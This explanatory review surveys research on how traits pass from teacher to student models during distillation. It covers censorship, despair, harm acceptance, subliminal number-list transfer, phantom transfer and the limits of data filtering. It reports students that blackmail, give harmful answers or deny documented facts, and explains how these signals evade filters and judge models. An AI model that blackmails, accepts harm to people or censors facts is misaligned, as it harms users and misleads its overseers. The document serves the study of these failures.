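The most surprising trait to transfer despite filtering was political censorship. The teacher, Qwen 3.5 9B, actively denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs. The student, the Llama 3.2 base model, denied about 1% before training. Conmy had Claude Haiku 4.5 read the whole training set and remove anything sensitive about China. It found only four such rollouts among 20,000, and the student trained on the rest still denied about 35% of the facts.

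That increase may not be entirely inherited. Before fine-tuning, a base model hardly acts as an assistant, so some of the false denials could come from a small model learning to answer confidently about things it doesn't know. Conmy also mentions early follow-up work suggesting that more general political content in the data may be responsible. But the teacher clearly matters once the data cover China. Conmy wrote 660 extra prompts on Chinese topics and added them to the original 20,000. The student denied 48% of the facts when trained with Qwen's answers to the extra prompts, and about 5% when trained with answers from the more honest Gemma 3 27B.

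Conmy and DeepMind disagree about negative emotion. Conmy's Qwen student became more despairing after learning from Gemma 3 27B than from Llama 3.1 70B, so the teacher did make a difference. Filtering didn't remove the effect. Conmy deleted all 1,011 rollouts that a judge model scored 1 out of 10 or higher for negative emotion, and the student still averaged 0.68. Combining the verdicts of several judging passes removed nearly twice as many rollouts but lowered the average only to 0.63, a change within the variation between training runs.

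The choice of teachers may explain the disagreement. Gemma 3 27B is one of the most despairing models known, and DeepMind's teachers may have differed from one another much less. The effect Conmy measured is also small. Most of the student's negative answers scored only 1 or 2, and a slightly noisier benchmark could miss them. The base model matters too. DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Flash expressed clearly more negative emotion than Olmo when both were trained on Olmo's data.

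### When censorship didn't carry over

In July 2026 the San Francisco company CTGT reported a test in which DeepSeek's censorship did not transfer to the student model. Semafor covered the test in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, and CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, described it in a post on the forum Hacker News, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*.

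CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance to OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. It then wrote 152 pairs of questions to separate reluctance to discuss China from reluctance to discuss sensitive subjects in general. Each pair matched a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor. Four judge models scored each answer from 0 to 100, and their scores had a 0.948 correlation with 96 scores from people. DeepSeek's scores on the two halves of the core political pairs differed by 45 points. Every student stayed within one point of the GPT-OSS model it started from.

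Semafor's headline overstates this result. GPT-OSS never had DeepSeek's censorship, so the test showed that one kind of training failed to introduce the trait, not that it removed existing censorship. Semafor notes that CTGT tested only one pair of models and didn't establish why the censorship didn't transfer. CTGT also sells distilled models, although it told Semafor that the ones it ships to customers don't use Chinese models.

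CTGT's training data covered only finance and, according to figures from the company's write-up quoted by a commenter under the post, consisted of a few hundred examples. Conmy, by contrast, used 20,000 rollouts on all kinds of subjects. Gorlla confirms that CTGT's data contained nothing sensitive about China, which was also nearly true of the Olmo rollouts. The student models also differed, since CTGT's was a finished assistant with its own way of answering political questions, while Conmy's Llama was a base model that had none.

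These differences are large enough for both results to be right. Fine-tuning a finished assistant on a few hundred finance problems from a Chinese teacher model probably carries little risk of passing on censorship. CTGT's test gives little reason to expect the same when a developer builds an assistant from a base model using a Chinese teacher's answers to general prompts.

### Correct answers from a harmful teacher

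Comparing two existing teachers always leaves some doubt about which of their differences affected the student. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, avoided much of this problem by making two opposed teachers from the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Claude Fable 5 wrote 22 short first-person scenarios for them, each ending in a decision. One teacher learned to continue with the choice that accepts harm to people, and the other with the choice that avoids it. During training, Tang and Yen also pushed each model's activations toward the opposite choice, so that it had to learn to make its assigned choice anyway.

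ManagerBench tested the trait with scenarios in which a model acting for an organization must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. Unmodified Qwen3-32B avoided the harm in 51% of scenarios, the harm-accepting version in 25%, and the harm-avoiding version in 56%. Neither modified version's scores on general ability or on refusing harmful requests changed significantly.

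Both teachers and the unmodified model then answered 16,364 science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every teacher answered correctly at least once, and used one correct answer from each teacher per question. The resulting training sets had the same questions, correct answers, and no harmful requests or refusals. A developer who checked them for accuracy and safety would have had little reason to reject either teacher's set.

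They trained three smaller assistants on each set: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. All three got better at held-out questions and moved towards their teacher's attitude to harm. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 59% of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31% after learning from the harm-accepting one. Granite's rates were 52% and 28%. Granite's result is better evidence of transfer between families, since both Qwen models come from Alibaba.

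The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Ministral still followed its teachers, with smaller differences, but Granite hardly did. Tang and Yen don't know why.

#### What carries the trait

To locate the trait in the text, Tang and Yen compared the two teachers' top choices for the next token at every position in an answer, giving both teachers the same answer up to that point. They call a position a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the answer would choose the token that appears there and the other teacher would choose a different one. Only about 2% of positions were divergence tokens. The words were ordinary, such as "how" and "rather" for the harm-accepting teacher and "hold" and "outcome" for the harm-avoiding one.

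Tang and Yen then retrained the students without counting those positions in the loss. The gap between the two Granite students shrank from 23.5 percentage points to 9.5, and the gap between the two Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions didn't shrink Qwen's gap much and slightly widened Granite's. So a small number of word choices accounts for a disproportionate share of the trait, but not all of it.

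This isn't a practical filter for developers, because it requires running both the teacher and a second version of it with the opposite trait on the same text. Nobody outside the company can do that with a closed assistant.

Having another model paraphrase the answers is more practical, but it worked less well. In all nine combinations of three rewriters and three students, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained more harm-avoiding than the student of the harm-accepting one. The rewriter could also influence the student itself. After Ministral rewrote the answers, Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance fell by 27 points with the harm-accepting teacher, but also by 10 points with the harm-avoiding one.

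The trait can pass even when the teacher writes none of the training text. When Tang and Yen used on-policy distillation, students of the harm-accepting teacher again avoided harm less often, by 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9 points for Granite.

#### Training it out afterwards

Tang and Yen also tried to repair the students with further training on safety data. SFT lowered harm avoidance to below 8% in every student, and the students complied with harmful requests far more often. DPO helped. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the student avoided harm, for students of the unmodified and the harm-accepting Qwen3-32B.

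| Student | Further training | Unmodified teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.6% | 31.0% | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 52.1% | 39.3% | 12.8 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 44.7% | 28.1% | 16.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | DPO | 72.5% | 65.5% | 7.0 |

After DPO, a Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher was much safer than an untreated student of the ordinary teacher. DPO also made Granite more cautious when only property was at stake, so part of the gain may be general caution. In Qwen2.5-7B, most of the inherited difference remained after DPO. Replacing the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unmodified model's answers also raised harm avoidance without a significant loss of accuracy, much as swapping answers had worked for DeepMind and Conmy.

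Tang and Yen chose extreme teachers, and we don't know how strongly ordinary differences, such as those between Claude and Gemini, would pass through correct maths answers. But their experiment shows that checking answers for correctness and harmful content isn't enough to stop a trait from passing to the student.

### Refusals are easier to lose

Refusing harmful requests doesn't seem to pass from teacher to student in the same way. In Tang and Yen's experiment, students of the harm-accepting teacher were no more likely than the others to comply with harmful requests on two standard benchmarks. This is weak evidence, because the teachers refused about equally often, so there was little difference to inherit.

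Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* provides better evidence. They took the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 as it stood just before post-training, trained it on about 25,000 of its SFT examples, and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, giving both sides of an argument, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing potentially harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again from the same starting point.

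For most behaviours, filtering worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top-ranked 10% of examples didn't make the model use such phrases any less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either.

The ranking methods were not at fault. Rosser and Lee tested them on a mixture of 6,000 harmless conversations and 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice. Training on this mixture made a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions 19% of the time. A judge model found 97% of the reckless examples, and removing the examples it selected brought the rate to zero.

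Refusal was the one behaviour in the main experiment that filtering clearly reduced. Training on coding problems alone produced the liberal lean and the habit of giving both sides, but it didn't raise refusals. The model began to refuse when Rosser and Lee added the examples most related to refusal back to the coding data, so a student apparently has to see refusals to learn them.

Developers who distil only a skill, by training a base model on a closed assistant's answers to maths and coding prompts, may get much of the assistant's general manner but not its refusals. The ChatGPT imitators of 2023 learned to decline toxic requests, but their training data consisted of broad conversations in which ChatGPT sometimes refused. Starting from an assistant that already refuses also carries some risk, since earlier work cited by Tang and Yen found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken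 safety training.

But Rosser and Lee's model was a rough version of an assistant. It gave usable answers about half the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3. A fully trained model might respond differently to filtering.

### Why deletion fails

Pretraining may have already fixed the trait, with SFT only bringing it out. This can't explain blackmail and date confusion in Gemini 3 Flash, because both were absent when the same base model learned from Olmo's answers. It does fit many of Rosser and Lee's behaviours well. Olmo 3 sees a lot of assistant-like text late in base training, and for some behaviours, starting the model's reasoning with "Okay" produced the full effect without SFT. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier checkpoint, before that text. Pretraining probably accounts for the habits that nearly all assistants share, but much less for those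 that distinguish one teacher from another.

Another explanation is that the SFT prompts leave some behaviour unspecified. If no prompt resembles a user who rejects every answer, the data doesn't show the student how to react, and it falls back on what it learned in pretraining. This would explain why negative emotion in Google DeepMind's runs changed with the prompts but hardly at all with the teacher. But it can't explain the roleplay result by itself. If the student had simply fallen back on pretraining once the roleplay prompts were deleted, it wouldn't have mattered which teacher answered the rest, and the student would have blackmailed no more often than one trained on Olmo's data. It blackmailed nearly as often as before the deletion, so something in Gemini's other answers must have contributed to the behaviour.

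The persona selection model could explain how traits pass to the student even after filtering. Marks and colleagues propose that a base model learns to imitate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them as the Assistant. They suggest asking of each training example, "What sort of character would say *y* in response to *x*?" Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character in other situations too.

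Their main evidence is a series of experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. A model trained to write code with security flaws that users hadn't asked for also began to talk about harming people. The broader harm didn't appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, although the code was essentially the same. On this account, adding flaws unasked suggests a malicious or careless character, while adding them on request suggests only an obedient one.

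The model predicts that deleting answers from the distillation data will often fail to remove a trait. Removing the roleplay answers leaves thousands of others that reflect the same character, and the student can infer from them how that character would handle roleplay. Swapping in different roleplay answers works because they contradict that inference directly. The model also fits the findings that Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts raised the blackmail rate and that coding data alone made Olmo lean liberal.

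For negative emotion, Conmy's test rules out the simplest version of this explanation, in which the student concludes that it *is* Gemma or Gemini and acts out what it has read about that model. The student that no longer identified itself as Gemma expressed just as much despair. Google DeepMind adds that its three traits responded differently to the same changes, so they can't all depend on a single quality of being Gemini.

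A looser version, in which the student infers a bundle of traits that may not have a name, is consistent with nearly every result here. This flexibility is also a weakness, because it is hard to say in advance which traits belong together. Few people would have guessed that blackmail depended on roleplay, and the DeepMind team found the connection only by trying subsets of the data. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the idea explains.

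Filters may also miss mild examples of the trait, which could add up. In Conmy's despair experiment, 93% of the additional rollouts caught by stricter filtering never scored above 2 out of 10, so there were borderline cases to miss. Removing them made almost no difference, though even fainter ones could remain. For censorship, the mild examples might be evasive answers about politics in general, which a filter for Chinese topics wouldn't catch. This explanation can't be ruled out in either case, and it doesn't require a theory about characters.

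They are a much less natural explanation for *Imprinting*. A correct solution to a physics problem isn't a mild case of accepting harm to people in any ordinary sense, and the word choices that carried much of the trait look harmless even to someone who knows where they are. These word choices resemble the hidden signals of subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from unrelated data. But that effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same weights, and Granite and Qwen3-32B started from different weights.

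## Traits carried by data that never mention them

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a language model a fondness for owls by training it on lists of numbers. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give a model a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that tells it to love owls. This makes it the teacher.
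2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers. In an example from Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the prompt lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the teacher continues with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Take the original model, without the owl prompt, and fine-tune it on the remaining lists. This makes it the student.
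5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal, with the question worded in many ways.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student. After training on lists written by a teacher with an assigned favourite animal or tree, the student mentioned that favourite over 60% of the time. A control student, whose teacher wrote the same kind of lists without an assigned favourite, mentioned it 12% of the time.

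Harmful tendencies passed to students in the same way. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher write number lists and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student trained on the lists still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. They also trained a student on written reasoning from a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Although they kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked harmless, the student became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

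Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed a hidden reference to the trait. They read many examples themselves, asked other models to classify the data, and put examples in a model's prompt to see if it would pick up the trait. None of these methods reliably revealed it. They also found that number lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. If the numbers contained a hidden reference to owls, Qwen should have been able to learn it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to a shared starting checkpoint.

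### Why imitation moves the rest of the model

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from what the teacher learned, whatever inputs are used.

The argument is simplest when the student's loss is the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Both models start from the same weights, *θ*₀. The teacher takes one small step to lower a loss *L*, such as one that rewards liking owls, and ends up at *θ*₀ + *εd*, where *ε* is a small number and *d* = −∇*L*(*θ*₀) is the direction in which *L* falls fastest. The matrix *J* gives the rate at which each output on the training inputs changes with each weight.

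1. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *εJd*.
2. One gradient step to shrink that difference changes the student's weights by *s* = *ηεJ*ᵀ*Jd*, where *η* is the student's learning rate.
3. The overlap between this step and the teacher's direction is *s*·*d* = *ηε*‖*Jd*‖². This is a squared length times two positive numbers, so it can't be negative.
4. The student's step changes *L* by about −*s*·*d*, so *L* falls or stays level.

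A toy model with two weights outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and training moves the teacher to (0.3, −0.1). On the input (1, 1), the teacher outputs 0.2 and the student 0, so a small training step toward the teacher's output raises both of the student's weights, say by 0.02. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the overlap (dot product) between the student's step and the teacher's change is still positive: 0.02 × 0.3 − 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.004.

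If the student starts at (1, 0) instead, it outputs 1, so the same learning rate lowers both weights by 0.08, and the overlap is −0.016. This step brings the student's output closer to the teacher's but moves its weights against the change the teacher learned, which is why the theorem requires both models to start from the same weights.

The theorem guarantees much less than the owl experiment showed. The overlap can be zero, which happens if the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on the chosen inputs. The theorem also covers only one training step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may stop following the teacher's direction, especially once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. A student trained on text learns from sampled words instead of full outputs, so it gets the same update only on average.

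*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes an extreme case of this effect in a small image classifier, using a set-up from Cloud and colleagues. The network has one set of outputs for naming handwritten digits and a second set of "ghost" outputs, and both depend on the same earlier layers. The teacher trains only on digits, so its ghost outputs change only because the shared layers do. A student with the same initial weights then learns to match the teacher's ghost outputs on images of random noise. After this training, the student can classify digits, though it has never trained on digits or on the teacher's answers about them.

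### A direction that carries the preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that in language models a single activation direction does most of the work. They measured how the system prompt "You love cats" shifted a model's activations on average, and called this shift the teacher's vector. The student's vector is the average shift that training on the teacher's numbers produced, measured without the cat prompt. As training went on, the student's vector lined up more and more with the teacher's. They then intervened on each vector in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B:

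| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the teacher's vector, instead of the cat prompt, while the model writes numbers | A student trained on the numbers acquires the preference |
| Keep the cat prompt but remove the teacher's vector | A student trained on the numbers acquires almost none of it |
| Add the student's vector to the original model | The model shows the preference without training |
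| Reset the student's activations along its vector to the original model's values | The student loses more than half of the preference |

On this account, the cat vector makes the model talk about cats. It also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, because of accidents in how that model's weights are arranged. Filtering removes the talk about cats but leaves the changes in the numbers. The student can predict those numbers a little better by learning the same vector, and the vector then makes it favour cats when asked about animals.

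The account also helps predict which preferences won't transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in Qwen. Steering couldn't make the model prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either. Peacocks were an exception at first, since steering worked but students didn't learn the preference after two passes through the data, though they did after ten.

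Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between animals and numbers is accidental. It could instead depend on meaning, as when a model that loves cats writes 9 more often because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should weaken a meaningful link but create more accidental ones. The students' shift in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. A workshop abstract with the same title gives 2.7 and 1.8, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that a stronger effect in noisy models doesn't prove that accidental links drive the effect in ordinary models.

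Their other results conflict with the steering-vector account. Students of a steered teacher learned the teacher's vector, but students of a teacher with a system prompt didn't, even though they acquired the preference about as well. The disagreement may come partly from how the two teams defined the vector. Blank and colleagues derived theirs from the system prompt, while Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from requests to talk about an animal. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a steering vector directly on numbers from prompted teachers, and it didn't reliably transfer the preference. Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector explains the whole effect, and so far it seems to explain the effect well in some models and only partly in others.

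#### More data makes it stronger

Blank and colleagues also concluded that subliminal learning needs LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and an optimizer such as Adam that scales each weight's step separately. Feng and colleagues showed that neither is necessary if the student gets enough different examples. They trained Qwen students on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. The students named cats as their favourite 3% of the time when all their weights were trained, and 87% of the time with the smallest possible LoRA. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset 40 times helped less than adding new lists.

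They suggest that limits on training favour simple solutions. Memorizing thousands of random-looking lists takes a lot of capacity, whereas a slight preference for cats is one small change that slightly improves predictions across all of them. If that's right, the usual ways of limiting how much fine-tuning changes a model can make hidden transfer stronger. In their experiments, adding a penalty on large weight changes did strengthen it.

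### What other researchers could reproduce

Outsiders can no longer repeat the main GPT-4.1 experiment because OpenAI has withdrawn the fine-tuning service it used. So van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B and added Mistral's Ministral-8B. They trained each student on 10,000 filtered answers and compared it with a student whose teacher had no assigned preference.

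The effect appeared again in Qwen, and more weakly in Gemma. It was strongest for politicians, a category the original study hadn't tried. A Qwen student whose teacher favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Chess moves also carried preferences, though less well than numbers. The effect grew stronger as the researchers shortened the numbers from three digits to one, although they had expected shorter numbers to leave less room for a hidden signal.

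Some of the transfers failed. Qwen students of elephant-, dog- and tiger-loving teachers named those animals less often than the control did. How the students were asked may explain part of this. When van der Weijden and colleagues asked Qwen students for a favourite animal, only about half the answers were valid, compared with 99% for the control. Feng and colleagues noticed that many of their Qwen students answered "Qwen" to this question but mentioned their teacher's animal in everyday answers, so asking for a one-word answer can miss much of what a student has learned.

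Ministral showed almost no effect for any trait or task. Van der Weijden and colleagues take this as a sign that developers may be able to avoid the vulnerability, but it's too early to conclude that because they used only one training recipe. Feng and colleagues found that the same data can transfer a preference strongly or hardly at all, depending on the learning rate and the number of examples. In Tang and Yen's *Imprinting* experiment, a Ministral-8B student did pick up a hidden trait, its teacher's attitude to harm, from correct answers to science questions.

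### When the student has a different base

The theorem assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, which isn't the case when a developer distils Claude or Gemini into another company's open base model. The theorem doesn't show that the effect disappears without that condition, so experiments are needed to test whether it does.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A Qwen3.6 teacher learned to count letters in words, then answered general instructions. Another copy of Qwen trained on those answers, and its letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, trained on the Qwen teacher's answers, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron was capable of learning the skill, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

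Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for weaker transfer in small base models, mostly from the Pythia and OLMo families. Using number lists, they tested many combinations of teacher, student and training settings, and counted a student only if it preferred the target animal more than every control did. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal among those students only.

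| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the lowest shares were well above chance, so a shared start isn't strictly necessary. But the typical effect between unrelated models was small, though a few Pythia pairs showed large rises, often after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

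Transfer between different models was more reliable with on-policy distillation, which passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs. This result matters less for closed teachers, because their providers rarely release the probabilities that the method needs. The signal was less hidden than in the number experiments, because the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

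The owl effect is therefore probably weak in a student trained only on a closed assistant's text, unless the two models share a base model. But ordinary answers can carry a teacher's preference in many more ways than a list of numbers can.

### Phantom transfer

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, reported that preferences do pass between model families through ordinary answers. They told teacher models to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, and to give short answers to general instructions. They removed answers that matched a list of words related to the target or that a judge model found favourable to it. They then asked students trained on the remaining answers to name a favourite country, religion or public figure.

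The preference passed from teacher to student in nearly every combination they tried. One teacher was the closed model GPT-4.1, and the students included Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, neither of which is an OpenAI model. In a further test with Gemma 3 as the teacher, Llama 3.1 8B named Reagan in 74% of answers and Qwen3-14B in 96%, while the controls never named him. For Catholicism the rates were 40% and 12%, so the strength of the effect varied a lot by student and target.

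Draganov and colleagues suspect that different models learn similar associations between a target and certain ways of writing. According to Feng and colleagues, Conmy, alone and with Casademunt and others, has attributed the cross-family results to faint traces of meaning that the filters missed. People and judge models can often identify the preference by reading the data, unlike in the owl experiment, where neither could find the trait in the numbers.

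Some traces are easy to see. A Gemma teacher told to love Britain evidently began to write like a British person. Draganov and colleagues list answers from this pro-UK data that passed the first filters, including one that recommends "bin liners" for a party and another that comforts a grieving friend with "Oh, love".

These obvious cases can't account for the whole effect. A better-informed judge, given the target and an explanation of the method, flagged 5.8% of the pro-UK answers. GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining answers still named the UK 56% of the time, compared with 50% when Draganov and colleagues instead removed a random tenth of the data. If the meaning of the answers carries the preference, many answers must each carry a little of it. A classifier trained on the data gives some support for this. Given a single answer, it identified which of five datasets the answer came from about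 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Paraphrasing provides better evidence for the objection. Hadley and Gultepe note that small changes, such as shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing, destroy the signal in subliminal data, as expected if the signal depends on one model's quirks. Phantom transfer mostly survived when a different model rewrote every answer. GPT-4.1 named Reagan 60% of the time after training on the rewritten data, compared with 80% after the random removal. Because a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning, faint meaning is more likely to carry the trait than a model-specific pattern is.

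One result doesn't fit this explanation well. Draganov and colleagues also steered a teacher towards the target and left its openly favourable answers in the data. Students mostly acquired less of the preference from this data than from a prompted teacher's filtered answers. If students simply absorbed the favourable content they read, the unfiltered data should have worked better. Draganov and colleagues call the result confusing, and nobody seems to have explained it yet.

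The same distinction helps explain the result in *Imprinting*, where a Qwen teacher's attitude to harm transferred to Granite, a model with a different base. The transfer also partly survived paraphrasing. A slight difference in how the teachers reasoned is therefore a more plausible explanation than a pattern specific to Qwen's weights.

For developers who distil a closed assistant into an unrelated base model, subtle meaning in the assistant's prose is therefore a greater concern than hidden codes in the numbers it generates. The size of the risk is hard to judge because Draganov and colleagues instructed their teacher models to favour something, and an assistant's ordinary leanings may leave weaker traces. However, Conmy passed blackmail and censorship between different companies' models using teachers that nobody had prompted to have those traits.

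## What is lost from the record of a model's training

In the experiments above, researchers chose the teacher and saved its answers, so they knew where a student's traits could have come from. Someone who downloads an open model usually knows much less. A full record of its training would show which texts the developer used, which models wrote them, and which texts gave the model a particular trait. These facts are harder to establish when the texts are a closed assistant's answers.

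### Texts, authors and causes

Developers could publish their training texts, but a developer who has trained on Claude's answers has a reason not to. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models, according to a November 2026 Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Publishing such a dataset could document a breach of contract. Even if published, the dataset would cover only the student's training. The books, web pages and human ratings that shaped the teacher's answers also affect the student, and only the teacher's developer knows what they were.

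An answer in a data file is plain text with no record of which model wrote it, unless someone adds one. Later processing can add text from other models. In one of the papers Reuters found, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Outsiders know that two OpenAI models were used because the researchers reported it.

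A model can also shape training data without writing any of it, so knowing who wrote a text isn't always enough to know whose behaviour it passes on. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against lists of criteria for reinforcement learning. If so, DeepSeek's own model wrote the answers and Claude influenced which ones training rewarded. Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek had Claude produce censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Claude would have written that text, but a student model trained on it would learn an evasiveness that DeepSeek had asked for.

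Labels can also be wrong. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, passed nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed customers the answers as Kimi's. If the claim is true, anyone who collected those answers as training data would have unknowingly recorded Kimi as the teacher instead of Claude.

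Finding out which texts caused a trait takes an experiment, even for someone who has all of them. Write *B*(*D*) for how often a model shows the trait after training on dataset *D*. The effect of a group of texts *S* is the change when the developer trains without it:

effect of *S* = *B*(*D*) − *B*(*D* without *S*)

Retraining for every possible group would take far too much compute, so training data attribution methods estimate the difference instead. Google DeepMind points out that these methods usually estimate the effect of removing a small amount of data, which works badly when many examples teach the same thing. Suppose that 4,000 of 10,000 answers carry a trait and that any 1,000 of them are enough to teach it. Removing up to 3,000 of them then changes nothing, so every small group has zero effect even though the 4,000 together cause the trait.

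Real traits are less abrupt than this. When Google DeepMind's team raised the share of Gemini's answers in random mixtures, the student's date confusion rose smoothly. Swapping answers can reveal causes that deleting them misses, but it requires the prompts, the original answers and a base model to retrain, and outsiders rarely have all three.

### Olmo 3, where the data are public

Olmo 3 is fully open, so it is close to the best case for tracing where a trait came from. Its use of other models' answers is also uncontroversial. The think tank CNAS (2026) cites it as an example of distillation by an open-weight developer, in contrast to "adversarial" distillation, which relies on unauthorized access.

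Suppose a reader wants to know why Olmo tells users that their feelings are valid. The reader can search the SFT data for the phrase and find every answer that contains it. This doesn't establish that those answers caused the habit, and Rosser and Lee's filtering experiment suggests that deleting them wouldn't remove it. But even if the reader proved that one sentence had taught Olmo the habit, they would still not know why the teacher wrote it. How much further they could get depends on the teacher:

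| What the reader wants to know | QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answer | GPT-4.1 wrote the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the answer says | Ai2 published it | Ai2 published it |
| Whether the teacher would write it again | Anyone can run the teacher | Only while OpenAI offers the model |
| What happens inside the teacher as it writes | Anyone can inspect its activations | Only OpenAI can inspect them |
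| Which training texts gave the teacher the habit | Only Alibaba or DeepSeek could trace them | Only OpenAI could trace them |

Someone with QwQ's weights might find an activation direction for reassurance and show by steering that this direction produces the phrase. That would explain how QwQ produces the phrase, but not where QwQ learned it. Alibaba could have put the phrase in a human-written example, rewarded it in reinforcement learning, or copied it from another assistant.

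It is disputed which models DeepSeek-R1 learned from. *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) recounts that after DeepSeek's sudden success in early 2025, OpenAI announced it was reviewing evidence that the company "may have improperly distilled" its models. If R1 did learn from GPT models, Olmo 3 Instruct learned from OpenAI's models both directly, through the GPT answers that Ai2 acknowledges using, and indirectly, through R1. Ai2's files can't settle whether R1 did because the missing training texts belong to DeepSeek.

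This gap limits what the blackmail experiments can explain. Olmo 3 doesn't blackmail, but its reasoning almost never mentions the opportunity, so Google DeepMind suspects it isn't capable enough. Its clean result therefore doesn't show that its training data are free of the trait. Gemini 3 Flash provides better evidence. When trained on Olmo's answers, it noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than when trained on other teachers' answers, but once it noticed, it was less likely to blackmail than with any other teacher. So something about QwQ's and R1's answers seems to make a capable student less likely to blackmail. A developer might well want to reproduce that effect, but whatever in Alibaba's and DeepSeek's training produced it isn't public.

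### What developers disclose

Few developers publish as much as Ai2, and voluntary disclosure seems to have declined in 2025. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led group, scores developers out of 100 on what they make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

The European Union's AI Act now requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including developers of free and open-source models, to publish a summary of its training content. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning.

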